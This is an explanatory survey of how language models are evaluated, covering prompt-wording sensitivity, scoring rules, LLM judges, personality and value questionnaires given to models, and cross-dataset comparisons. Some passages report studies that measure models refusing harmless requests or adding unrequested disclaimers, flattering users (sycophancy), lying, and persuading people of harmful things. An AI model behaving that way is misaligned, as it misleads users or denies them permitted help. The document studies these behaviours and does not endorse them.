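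If 40 marks change when a tester switches from wording A to another wording, that alone doesn't show that the wording matters. If 38 marks also change when the tester repeats wording A, the model's answers vary from run to run and the wording has little effect. If only two change, the wording accounts for nearly all of the difference.

### From one prompt to many

Melanie Sclar and colleagues made this problem widely known with *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They changed formatting details that wouldn't matter to a human reader, such as separators and spacing. The largest resulting change in accuracy was 76 percentage points, which is not a typical result.

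In *State of What Art?* (2024), Moran Mizrahi and colleagues found that rewording the instructions could also change which model scored highest. They recommend using many instruction templates and summarizing the scores in a way that fits the purpose. An evaluator measuring robustness should average a model's scores over a large collection of prompts. A company building a product can choose its own prompt, so it should compare each model's score under that model's best one.

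*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how many prompts are needed to measure a model's performance reliably. It treats the model's score as depending on a prompt drawn at random from all those with the same meaning, including versions with different phrasings, option labels and spacing. A sample of prompts is large enough if both the average and the variance of its scores have at least a 90% chance of being within 0.01 of their true values. Since running every possible prompt is impossible, the tester runs one inexpensive model on a large number, say 100, and treats the resulting average and variance as the true values. She then draws progressively smaller samples from those 100 to find the smallest size that meets the standard.

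A simplified calculation for the average alone, assuming scores follow a bell curve across prompts, puts the required number of prompts at about (1.645 × SD)², where SD is the standard deviation in percentage points. A standard deviation of 1 point requires 3 prompts, 2 points require 11, and 5 points require 68, so a fixed number of prompts can be more than one test needs and too few for another.

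Lior and colleagues applied the method to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The required number varied by model and benchmark. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so a company could have picked a prompt that ranked its own model first. The method doesn't separate the effect of wording from run-to-run noise, but a tester who only wants a dependable average may not need to.

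### Ten prompts against five reruns

In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) measured how much the answers of nine open models varied with prompt wording and with random sampling. They gave each model ten ordinary prompts per benchmark, and ran one of those prompts five times at a temperature of 0.7. Their *consistency rate* is the pairwise agreement between a model's final answers to the same item, averaged over all items.

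The table shows results for two of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with up to ten options) and MATH (competition problems).

| Model | Benchmark | Consistency, ten prompts | Consistency, five reruns | Accuracy, ten prompts | Accuracy, five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | MMLU-Pro | 79.8% | 83.3% | 69.5–73.9% | 72.6–72.9% |
| | MATH | 69.8% | 68.0% | 67.9–72.5% | 70.2–71.1% |
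| Mistral Large | MMLU-Pro | 70.2% | 76.0% | 49.9–68.5% | 65.3–66.0% |
| | MATH | 69.7% | 68.6% | 69.7–72.0% | 70.5–71.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | MMLU-Pro | 49.1% | 92.5% | 34.6–44.8% | 44.4–44.9% |
| | MATH | 58.3% | 68.3% | 56.5–58.6% | 57.2–58.6% |

On MATH, the two large models changed their answers about as often between reruns as between prompts. Without the reruns, researchers could have blamed the wording for changes that random sampling causes about as often. Llama's average accuracy, however, varied by 4.6 points across the prompts but only 0.9 across the reruns. There were ten prompts and only five reruns, but that would explain only a small part of the difference. The likely reason is that random changes mostly cancel out over 5,000 problems, while a prompt that helps or hurts tends to push many answers in the same direction.

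Reruns alone can be misleading. Qwen2 7B gave very stable answers on MMLU-Pro across identical reruns, but its answers matched less than half the time across different prompts. It was also wrong on more than half of the questions.

One MMLU-Pro prompt, which told the model to reply with only a single letter, lowered every model's score. Nalbandyan and colleagues call the drop curious and leave the prompt out of most of their analysis, although the ranges in the table seem to include it. The instruction probably lowers scores because it stops the model from working through the question before answering, whereas several of the other prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning. If so, the prompt changes the task and not just its wording. Leaving it out raises Llama 3.1 70B's lowest score across the prompts from 54.8% to 63.6%, so a range can depend heavily on whether the tester counts one unusual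 prompt as equivalent to the others. Messing's results on MMLU depended on a similar decision.

### Moving the right answer

Nalbandyan and colleagues also reordered the answer options so that every correct answer was in position A, then in position B, and so on. Depending on the position, the accuracy of a small Mistral model on AGIEval, a collection of questions from standardised exams, ranged from 36% to 65%. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the two largest Llama 3.1 models ranged from one point to twelve.

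Putting every correct answer in the same position is a deliberately severe test. A model that favours A when it is unsure scores higher when every correct answer is A and lower when every correct answer is D. If the correct answers were spread evenly, these gains and losses would largely cancel, and the average score would change much less. The test is therefore good at exposing a preference for one position, but it exaggerates how much shuffling the options would change an ordinary benchmark score.

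### Rewording the question itself

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions but not the instructions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new versions, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a polite tone". Software then discarded any version that shared at least 80% of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini checked that each remaining version had the same meaning as the original, and a separate model checked that the two implied each other.

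Besides average accuracy, Faghih and colleagues report how often a model is right on at least one wording of a question and how often it is right on all of them. These measures resemble pass@k and pass^k, with wordings in place of repeated runs. On TruthfulQA, some models were right on at least one wording for about 30% more of the questions than they got right in the original form. Faghih and colleagues think this gap reflects knowledge that the models have but can't always retrieve. They argue that a correct answer is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, because a model asked for the capital of France, for example, could name thousands of cities.

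That argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that doesn't know an answer guesses among a few plausible cities, not all the cities in the world. If it has a 20% chance of guessing right each time, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.8⁹) of being right at least once in nine independent tries. The gap probably reflects a mix of real knowledge, luck and run-to-run noise, which the design can't separate.

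Flawed rewordings may also account for part of the inconsistency. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, eight models scored above 90% in the original wording. Each model's average accuracy across the wordings was 4 to 6 points lower, although the answer it gave most often to each problem was almost as accurate as before. Human checkers agreed that only about 92% of the reworded GSM8K problems they saw had the same meaning as the originals. If the other 8% have a different correct answer, or none, every strong model will be marked wrong on them, which alone could explain a drop of that size. With eight rewordings per problem and an independent 8% chance of a flaw in each, about half of the problems would have at least one flawed version.

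Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter, which kept a rewording only if GPT-5 also accepted it. Human agreement rose to about 98%. The share of problems on which the original answer and the majority answer got different marks fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. The paper concludes that its findings don't depend on the filter. This is true of the general pattern, but a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency disappeared for the strongest models. The numbers are small, around a dozen problems per model, but they suggest that a test of a very accurate model needs unusually strictly filtered rewordings.

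Faghih and colleagues also tried to use rewording as a remedy. They asked models to write several versions of a question before answering it. On SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers than before. Most of them also gave many more wrong ones:

| Model | Correct, before and after | Incorrect, before and after | Not attempted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
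| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose by 3 points and its wrong answers by 29, mainly because it stopped giving "I don't know" answers. Only GPT-4.1 shows a small gain in correct answers without a comparable increase in errors.

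### More agreement on the wrong answer

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) measures consistency across wordings with a statistic called PC@k. The tester writes k versions of a prompt, runs each with greedy decoding, and takes the share of responses that match the most common one. The average over all prompts is the model's "semantic stability".

Flouro and Chadwick removed some of the parameters of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and retrained the rest to imitate a larger model. Stability rose from 23.8% in the original model to 55.9% in a version with 32% of the parameters removed. In a second set of results in the same paper, stability rose only from 0.30 to 0.32 on 50 mathematics prompts and fell from 0.44 to 0.23 on 50 factual prompts. They don't explain why these results differ so much from the first set. They tested only one model and work for a company that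 is seeking a patent on its compression method, so the 55.9% figure needs independent confirmation.

Flouro and Chadwick's most useful result is an example in which they asked two models for the largest planet in ten ways. The original model answered Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, for a PC@10 of 0.2. The compressed model scored 0.6 because it answered "the sun" six times. Most people would call this a hallucination, but Flouro and Chadwick reserve the word for answers that change with the wording. A user who relied on the compressed model would be worse off. The two researchers advise always reporting stability together with accuracy.

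### When the scoring rule creates the variation

All of these experiments assume that the scoring works equally well for every wording. Hua and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, and that this explains much of the sensitivity other researchers have reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Four of the models were small open ones, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

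Testers often score multiple-choice benchmarks by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each option and counting the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write an answer. The templates labelled the options in different ways, such as "A" or "Option 1", and some asked for a full phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that is about to write "I have chosen" may give very little probability to any letter as its next word, and the small differences between the letters may not reliably show which answer it would have given.

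Gemma 2's results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, look like a failure of this kind. When Hua and colleagues scored it by probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90% depending on the template. When a judge instead compared its written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

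The models' ranking became more stable as well. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between templates for the four open models.

| Benchmark | Scored by probabilities | Scored by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Older models showed the same effect, so the improvement isn't simply due to newer models handling odd prompts better. Llama 2's average accuracy was 37% with probability scoring and 56% with a judge, and the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2.

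Scoring can also work without a judge if it accepts a right answer in any reasonable form. On MATH, the usual software extracts the final answer and checks whether it is mathematically equal to the correct one, so it accepts different ways of writing the same number. The correlation between templates was 0.96 with both this software and the judge. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the usual software counts matching words, so it gives "fifty years" only half marks when the expected answer is "50 years".

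Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may come more from how models are evaluated than from a flaw in the models. Their human check, on 50 questions from each benchmark, supports this for average scores but not for individual answers. Only 73% of the questions got the same mark under every template. For Gemma 2, the share was 86% on ARC-Challenge but 52% on GPQA Diamond, which is much harder.

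A question counts towards the 27% if just one of the 12 templates produces a different mark, so the figure can be high even when deviations are rare. If each template independently had a 2.6% chance of producing a different mark, 27% of questions would be affected. Some of the deviations may also be run-to-run noise, since the study has no repeats. But 27% is still too many to support the claim that the templates have "minimal impact" on correctness.

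### Judges are sensitive to wording too

Replacing a rigid rule with a judge also introduces the judge's own sensitivity to wording. Partly in response to Hua and colleagues, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this sensitivity by testing 25 judges on 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. The table shows the average loss of agreement caused by rewording, among judges whose repeats were stable enough.

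| Task | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Coherence still had the largest loss when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced its five-point scale to two levels, which left no more ways to disagree than a choice between two options. Newer judges weren't always more stable. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6 points on coherence, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.

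Seven of the 25 judges come from the same company, so they don't count as seven independent pieces of evidence. After adjusting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show that the loss exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they consider important in practice, only for coherence and for judging whether statements are true.

A smaller experiment in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two judge prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials of each. Changing the prompt altered the majority verdict on several questions, so averaging over repeats did not remove the effect. However, one prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the two differed in more than wording.

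These results don't overturn Hua and colleagues' findings, because the judges had different tasks. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer and asked only whether the model's answer matched it. The judges in *JudgeSense* had no reference answer when deciding whether a statement was true, and no fixed standard when assessing coherence. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues' judge agreed almost perfectly with the human markers, with a kappa of at least 0.98. On NarrativeQA, where answers are short phrases in the model's own words, kappa was only 0.67. They got similar results with a second judge, but they did not reword the judge's instructions. A judge with a reference answer is therefore a reasonable way to measure a model's sensitivity to wording. When a judge has no reference answer or fixed standard, the tester should also reword the judge's instructions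 and measure how much of the variation this causes.

### Why reported effects range from tiny to huge

Some researchers report that wording can move accuracy by dozens of points, and others that it hardly matters. Much of the disagreement comes from what they count. Faghih and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA support very different headlines:

| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
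| Change in accuracy when the majority answer across wordings counts | +0.1 points |
| Change in average accuracy across wordings | −0.9 points |
| Questions where the original and the majority answers have different labels | 13.9% |
| Questions with at least two different labels across the wordings | 29.7% |

The last figure and the range between the best and worst prompt will usually increase as the tester adds wordings. The standard deviation does not tend to increase, so it makes the same data look less variable.

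The measured rate of change also depends on the denominator. In the invented example with 60 correct answers under each wording, 40% of all marks changed and 20% of all questions went from right to wrong. Those 20 questions were a third of the 60 that the model first answered correctly. A user who has seen a correct answer and wants to know whether the model would still be right if the question were reworded needs that last figure.

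The scoring rule can matter more than everything else, as it did for Gemma 2. A reader who sees a very large effect should first check whether the lowest scores are close to what guessing would produce, because scores that low suggest that the software failed to read the answers.

The kind of edit explains other differences between results. Making a prompt politer doesn't change the task, but telling the model to reply with one letter may prevent it from reasoning. Moving every correct answer to the same position is meant to expose a bias. Sclar and colleagues searched for formats that changed the results, while Hua and colleagues didn't choose their templates for their effect, so it isn't surprising that Sclar and colleagues found larger extremes.

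Finally, consistency varies with the model and the difficulty of the question. Among the Qwen3 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, the original and majority answers to GSM8K problems got different marks 17.7% of the time for the smallest model and 4.1% for the largest. Letting the models reason at length before answering improved their accuracy and consistency but did not make them fully consistent. When Nalbandyan and colleagues reran one prompt on MATH, 85% of the answers to the easiest problems were the same in every run, compared with 30% for the hardest.

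The studies suggest that ordinary rewording usually changes a capable model's average score by a few points at most, as long as the scoring method can parse the answers. It changes the result on a much larger share of individual questions, but without repeated runs of the same wording, it is unclear how many of those results would have changed anyway.

### Rewording tests of honesty and flattery

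Most of this evidence concerns questions with correct answers. Tests of alignment, which look for behaviour such as lying or flattery, often use a few carefully written scenarios, so the wording of each one could matter more. In 2026, participants in an AI safety training programme ran a small five-day experiment to check this. They tested 14 models for dishonesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

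The researchers used only two or three base prompts for each test and had GPT-4o-mini write 26 variations, from typing errors to changes of tone and framing. They ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times, so they could compare the effect of rewording with the ordinary differences between repeated runs of the same prompt. They expected larger models to be more stable, and changes of tone or framing to have more effect than typing errors.

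The results supported neither expectation. The effects differed between models and between tests, with no clear pattern. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score more than rerunning the test did, but this was less clear on the other two tests. Presenting a situation as hypothetical had the most consistent effect, making models more sycophantic. Weaker models were more affected, although a few old Llama models account for most of that trend.

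The experiment was too small to rule out important effects. With two base prompts and four runs of each variation, a model's score on the dishonesty test is based on only eight answers per variation. If the model lies half the time, the standard error is √(0.25/8), or about 18 percentage points, so only a very large change would stand out. Many models also scored close to the minimum or maximum on the base prompts, which left little room for change in one direction. The finding about hypothetical framing deserves a follow-up, but with 26 variations on three tests, it could be due to chance. A hypothetical request also differs slightly from a real one, so some change in behaviour may be reasonable.

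### A harness can hide sensitivity to wording

The harness around a model can also affect how sensitive the model seems to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the same judge through a direct connection and inside an agent harness. Inside the harness, the judge's agreement with itself fell, both on identical instructions and between different wordings. It fell further on identical instructions, so the difference between the two shrank. Rewording therefore appeared to have a smaller effect, which could be mistaken for greater robustness.

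## Questionnaires on traits and values, and whether the answers hold across contexts

Questions about personality and values have no correct answers, so a tester can only check whether a model's self-descriptions stay consistent and whether its behavior matches them.

Psychologists measure traits mostly by asking people about themselves. A typical test lists statements such as "I am talkative", which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A person's score on a trait is the average rating for the statements about it. The most common tests cover the *Big Five* traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Researchers give the same statements to language models, often each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

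A questionnaire can have high *internal consistency*, meaning that answers to its statements vary together, and high *stability*, meaning that scores barely change on another run or in another context, and still not predict how a model behaves. If these tests did predict behaviour, a few hundred short questions could replace expensive studies of it.

### Runs, personas or models as the sample

Psychologists calculate Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, from the answers of the people they recruit. With language models, researchers can use answers from repeated runs of one model, from *personas* (characters they tell one model to play) or from different models, and the choice changes what the statistics mean.

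| Sample | What a high alpha means | What a high test-retest correlation means |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one model | Random changes in the answers go together across statements | Nothing useful, because run 3 today has no counterpart tomorrow |
| Personas played by one model | The model plays each character coherently across statements | The characters keep their order |
| Different models | Models that agree with one statement tend to agree with the others | The models keep their order |

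A model that answers 4 to every statement on every run is perfectly consistent, but alpha is undefined because the scores have no variance. If its answers vary slightly and independently, alpha is close to zero.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 60-statement Big Five test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Without personas, the models' answers varied too little to analyse, even at higher temperatures. The team then had each model play 100 characters, each described in a few short statements such as "I love to hike". GPT-4's average alpha was 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.87 for people. This measures how coherently GPT-4 plays different characters and doesn't show that it has a stable personality of its own.

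### Agreeing with everything

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in surveys of people. Test designers guard against it with reversed statements, such as "I am quiet" in a test of extraversion. On a 1-to-5 scale, they score a reversed statement as 6 minus the answer, so a 5 counts as a 1.

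Suppose three models take a four-statement test of extraversion. For every statement, model A answers 5, model B answers 4 and model C answers 3.

| Total score | No reversed statements | One reversed | Two reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Model B | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Model C | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Alpha | 1 | 0 | Undefined |

1. The scores on each statement have a variance of 1, so the four variances add up to 4.
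2. With no reversed statements, the variance of the totals is 16, and alpha is (4/3) × (1 − 4/16) = 1.
3. With one reversed statement, the variance of the totals is 4, and alpha is (4/3) × (1 − 4/4) = 0.
4. With two, the totals are identical, so their variance is zero and the formula breaks down.

In the first version, yes-saying alone produces a perfect alpha, even though none of the models' answers depend on the content of the statements. In the last version, every model averages exactly 3. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) notes that people's Big Five averages are also near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. A model that gives the same answer to everything can therefore look like an average person, so similar averages are weak evidence of a human-like personality.

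In the 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues measured acquiescence by subtracting the average score on reversed statements from the average on the others. A model that always answers 5 would have a difference of 4. The difference averaged about zero among a million people who had taken the test online, but it was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 0.6 for GPT-4. GPT-4's figure is higher than 89% of people's, which is suggestive but not clearly abnormal.

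### Whether a test measures the same thing in models and people

Even a model that reads every statement carefully may not answer for the same reasons as a person. A common way to describe an answer is

answer to a statement = baseline + loading × trait level + noise

The *loading* is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. A test has *measurement invariance* if respondents with the same trait level are equally likely to give each answer, regardless of their group. Suppose people agree with "I talk a lot" mainly because they are sociable, while models agree because their training favours long answers. A score of 4 then means different things for a person and a model, so comparing their scores is a mistake.

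Nobody can observe the trait level directly, so researchers check whether the answers correlate in the same pattern in both groups. Sühr and colleagues did this with their 100 personas, using a fit index where 0.95 or more is acceptable. When they assumed that all statements about a trait measure a single thing, the fit was poor for both GPT-4 (0.78) and people (0.79). When they divided each trait into the three narrower ones the test's designers intended, the fit rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had the higher alpha, but its answers didn't have the structure that the scoring relies on.

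A hundred personas is a small sample for a 60-statement test, another set might give a different structure, and the models are old. But the result shows why alpha can't establish that a test measures the same traits in models as in people.

### Values after an unrelated conversation

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, found that GPT-3.5's scores on ten personal values all changed with the topic of an earlier conversation, such as chess or poetry. Nine of the ten also changed with the musical genre described in a paragraph placed before the question, and writing the questions as C++ code lowered the score for benevolence. People's values don't usually depend on context in this way. The researchers conclude that a model is more like a mixture of perspectives from its training text than one individual, and that each context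 brings out a different perspective.

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, extended the test to 21 models. They told each model to play either 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people, and had it chat with a copy of itself about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. Then they gave it a 40-item questionnaire on the same ten values and calculated two correlations between each pair of topics.

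*Rank-order stability* is how well the personas keep their order on one value across conversations. If Gandalf scores higher than Gollum on benevolence after a chat about chess, he should also score higher after a chat about poetry. *Ipsative stability* is how well one persona keeps the order of its own values across conversations, for example by always ranking tradition above pleasure.

Rank-order stability was low for every model. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct was the most stable, at 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people, while the two versions of GPT-3.5 reached only 0.20 and 0.15 for the fictional characters. In studies of people, the equivalent correlation was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12, and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The comparison favours the models, since the people had years to change and the models only switched topics. Some of the instability may be random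 variation in the answers rather than an effect of the topic, but either would make a simulated population unreliable.

Without a persona, Mixtral and Qwen 72B had higher ipsative stability (0.84 and 0.73) than the two groups of people (0.66 and 0.59). Because the comparison strongly favors the models, these results don't show that any of them has values as stable as a person's.

As the chat grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to 0.16, while its ipsative stability stayed high. Each character still ranked its values in a steady order, but that order was increasingly the same for all of them. A tester who measured only ipsative stability would have missed that the model was playing the characters less distinctly.

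### A questionnaire written for models

One possible reason personality tests fail is that they ask about human traits. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. He then used the pattern of answers to select 100 items that form five scales.

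The scales did well on the usual internal checks. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each scale, and the models' scores correlated at 0.965 or more between runs. Acquiescence was small, with gaps of at most 0.22 points between direct and reversed items, though two scales kept few reversed items.

However, this stability did not hold across question formats. Contreras wrote both statements for the models to rate and short scenarios in which they choose one of four actions. Both covered the same tendencies, but the resulting rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

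To measure behaviour, he collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language-model judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Scale | Alpha | Self-report and people's ratings | People's and judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
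| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings (interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings can't fully explain this weak correlation, because people and judges agreed fairly well on how guarded each model was, while the models' own guardedness scores had no clear relation to either group's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

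Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after a correction for noise, but with only 25 models, the interval around the uncorrected value runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (correlation 0.12).

On the responsiveness scale, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's, so a developer who checked the scale only against judges would have thought it worked. The difference is barely statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If the difference is real, a shared idea of what a helpful assistant is like may affect both how models describe themselves and how they judge others.

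### Low scores for prejudice

Jung and colleagues gave models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The results were moderately stable overall, though reversing the answer options left only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism test unchanged. The scores were also related to one another as psychologists would expect, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. This is some evidence that the tests measure something real, but with 17 models, the confidence interval for that correlation reaches about zero. The correlation could also come from safety training that teaches models to reject offensive statements, which would lower both scores.

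In the behavioural test for racism, models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. Models with lower racism scores on the questionnaire tended to be more biased, recommending better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. Within a family, larger models often had lower questionnaire scores and more biased recommendations. Jung and colleagues used only one behavioural test for each trait, so other tests might agree better with the questionnaires. But a developer who relied on the questionnaire scores could have chosen one of the more biased models.

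### Measuring the gap in points

A weak correlation between a questionnaire and a task might mean only that the task has little to do with the trait. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, tried to rule this out by testing the tasks on people first. They kept 11 tasks in which people's decisions correlated with their Big Five answers (correlations of 0.21 to 0.54). In each task, the respondent chooses a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to give someone, and then explains the choice. A GPT-5.4 judge converts the response to a trait score, which Yang and colleagues adjust to match the spread of human scores.

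The gap is the squared difference between a model's questionnaire score and its behaviour score, averaged over the five traits and three runs. It was 0.445 for people and larger for 11 of the 14 models, reaching 2.17 for MiniMax M2.5. The differences were especially large for neuroticism. GLM-5 scored 1.08 out of 5 on the questionnaire but 3.39 based on its decisions.

A small gap doesn't always indicate self-knowledge. The smallest, 0.189, belongs to a tiny Qwen model that mostly scored near the middle of the scale on both tests. Conversely, a questionnaire could rank models perfectly and still leave a large gap if every model rated itself one point calmer than it was. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the published neuroticism scores have a correlation of about −0.4 across the 14 models, although with so few models this is also compatible with no relationship.

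The human baseline comes from at most 94 people, all tested in Chinese. Using it also assumes that a decision reveals the same trait in a model as in a person, which is another form of measurement invariance.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Broad personality traits don't predict specific actions well in people either. Kocielnik and colleagues note that the correlations rarely exceed about 0.20, whereas correlations between a person's stated intention to do a particular thing and actually doing it reach about 0.47. A fair test of models should therefore include specific questions. They compared the Big Five with questions about the model's attitudes and intentions towards each task, such as how carefully it intends to turn over cards in a gambling game.

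When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour much better. On the tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, their average correlation with behaviour across each model's different settings was 0.40, close to the human figure. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07.

A developer wants to question a model once and predict what it will do in other conversations. The next table shows the results when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The second-to-last column compares each model's answers between the two set-ups, and the last column compares its behaviour.

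| Task | Prediction, same conversation | Prediction, separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the prediction failed because the behaviour changed while the self-reports remained fairly stable. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that a model asked to evaluate a way of behaving tends to adopt it, even without being told to, so the questionnaire acts as a weak instruction. Once the questionnaire is no longer in the conversation, its influence disappears, and so does the correlation between self-reports and behaviour.

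The honesty results are the best evidence in favour of self-reports, because most of the correlation remained across conversations. The implicit bias results were also stable, but in the opposite direction. A model made more stereotyped associations under the settings in which it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, since people who try to suppress a bias can show the same pattern. Testers could still use the answers if they knew about the reversal, but would be misled if they took them at face value.

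The results also depended on the model. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average correlation in separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. A self-report can therefore be a useful, easily collected signal for a particular model and behaviour, but the developer first has to check it against that behaviour measured in separate conversations.

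### Giving a model a persona

Giving models a persona made their self-reports more stable in most of Kocielnik and colleagues' comparisons, but it didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked one. For honesty, the correlation across conversations fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

Yang and colleagues found a similar difference when they told models to be high or low on a trait. In 12 of 14 models, the questionnaire answers were closer to the assigned level than the decisions were. A company that checks a customer-service persona with a questionnaire may therefore overestimate how well the persona controls what the model does.

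They reduced the gap by having the model state its persona's traits, work out which ones matter in the situation, and plan how to act on them before deciding. The average gap fell from 1.13 to 0.89 across 13 models, with one run each. Much of the benefit may come from reminding the model of its persona. In a comparison on seven models, the full procedure reduced the gap by an average of 0.42, and a simple reminder alone reduced it by 0.33.

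## Comparing many models across datasets

Scores are useful only if they predict behaviour outside the questionnaire or carry over to data outside the benchmark that produced them. To check whether benchmark scores carry over, researchers score many models on two datasets. They plot each model as a point, with its score on the first dataset on the horizontal axis and its score on the second on the vertical axis, and fit a line through the points.

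A good fit can seem to show that the models keep their order, that scores on one dataset predict scores on the other, or that scores don't fall. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose five models take an original test and three new ones:

| Model | Original | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 75 | 85 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 65 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 49 | 70 |
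| 4 | 60 | 45 | 48 | 75 |
| 5 | 50 | 35 | 47 | 80 |

On test B, as in the earlier example with two prompts, the models keep their order and a straight line predicts every new score exactly, but every model scores 15 points lower. On test C, the models also keep their order, but the best straight line accounts for only 57% of the variance in the new scores. (This share is called R², and for a straight line it is the square of Pearson's r.) On test D, a line again predicts every score exactly and the average stays at 70, but the best model has become the worst.

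### Image classifiers on a line

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which choose a label for a picture. Around 2018, several teams rebuilt popular test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models did worse on the new versions, although people did about equally well on both. Still, when each model's accuracy on the new version was plotted against its accuracy on the original, the points lay almost exactly on a line.

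Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how far this pattern extends. They compared *in-distribution* data, which come from the same source as the training data, with *out-of-distribution* data, which come from a different one. For each pair of datasets, they followed three steps:

1. Train many models on data from one source, varying the type of model, its settings, the amount of data and the length of training.
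2. Test every model on unseen examples from that source and on examples from the other.
3. Plot the two accuracies against each other.

They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods that copy the label of the most similar training image to large neural networks. The table shows some of the results.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
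| | CIFAR-10 photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
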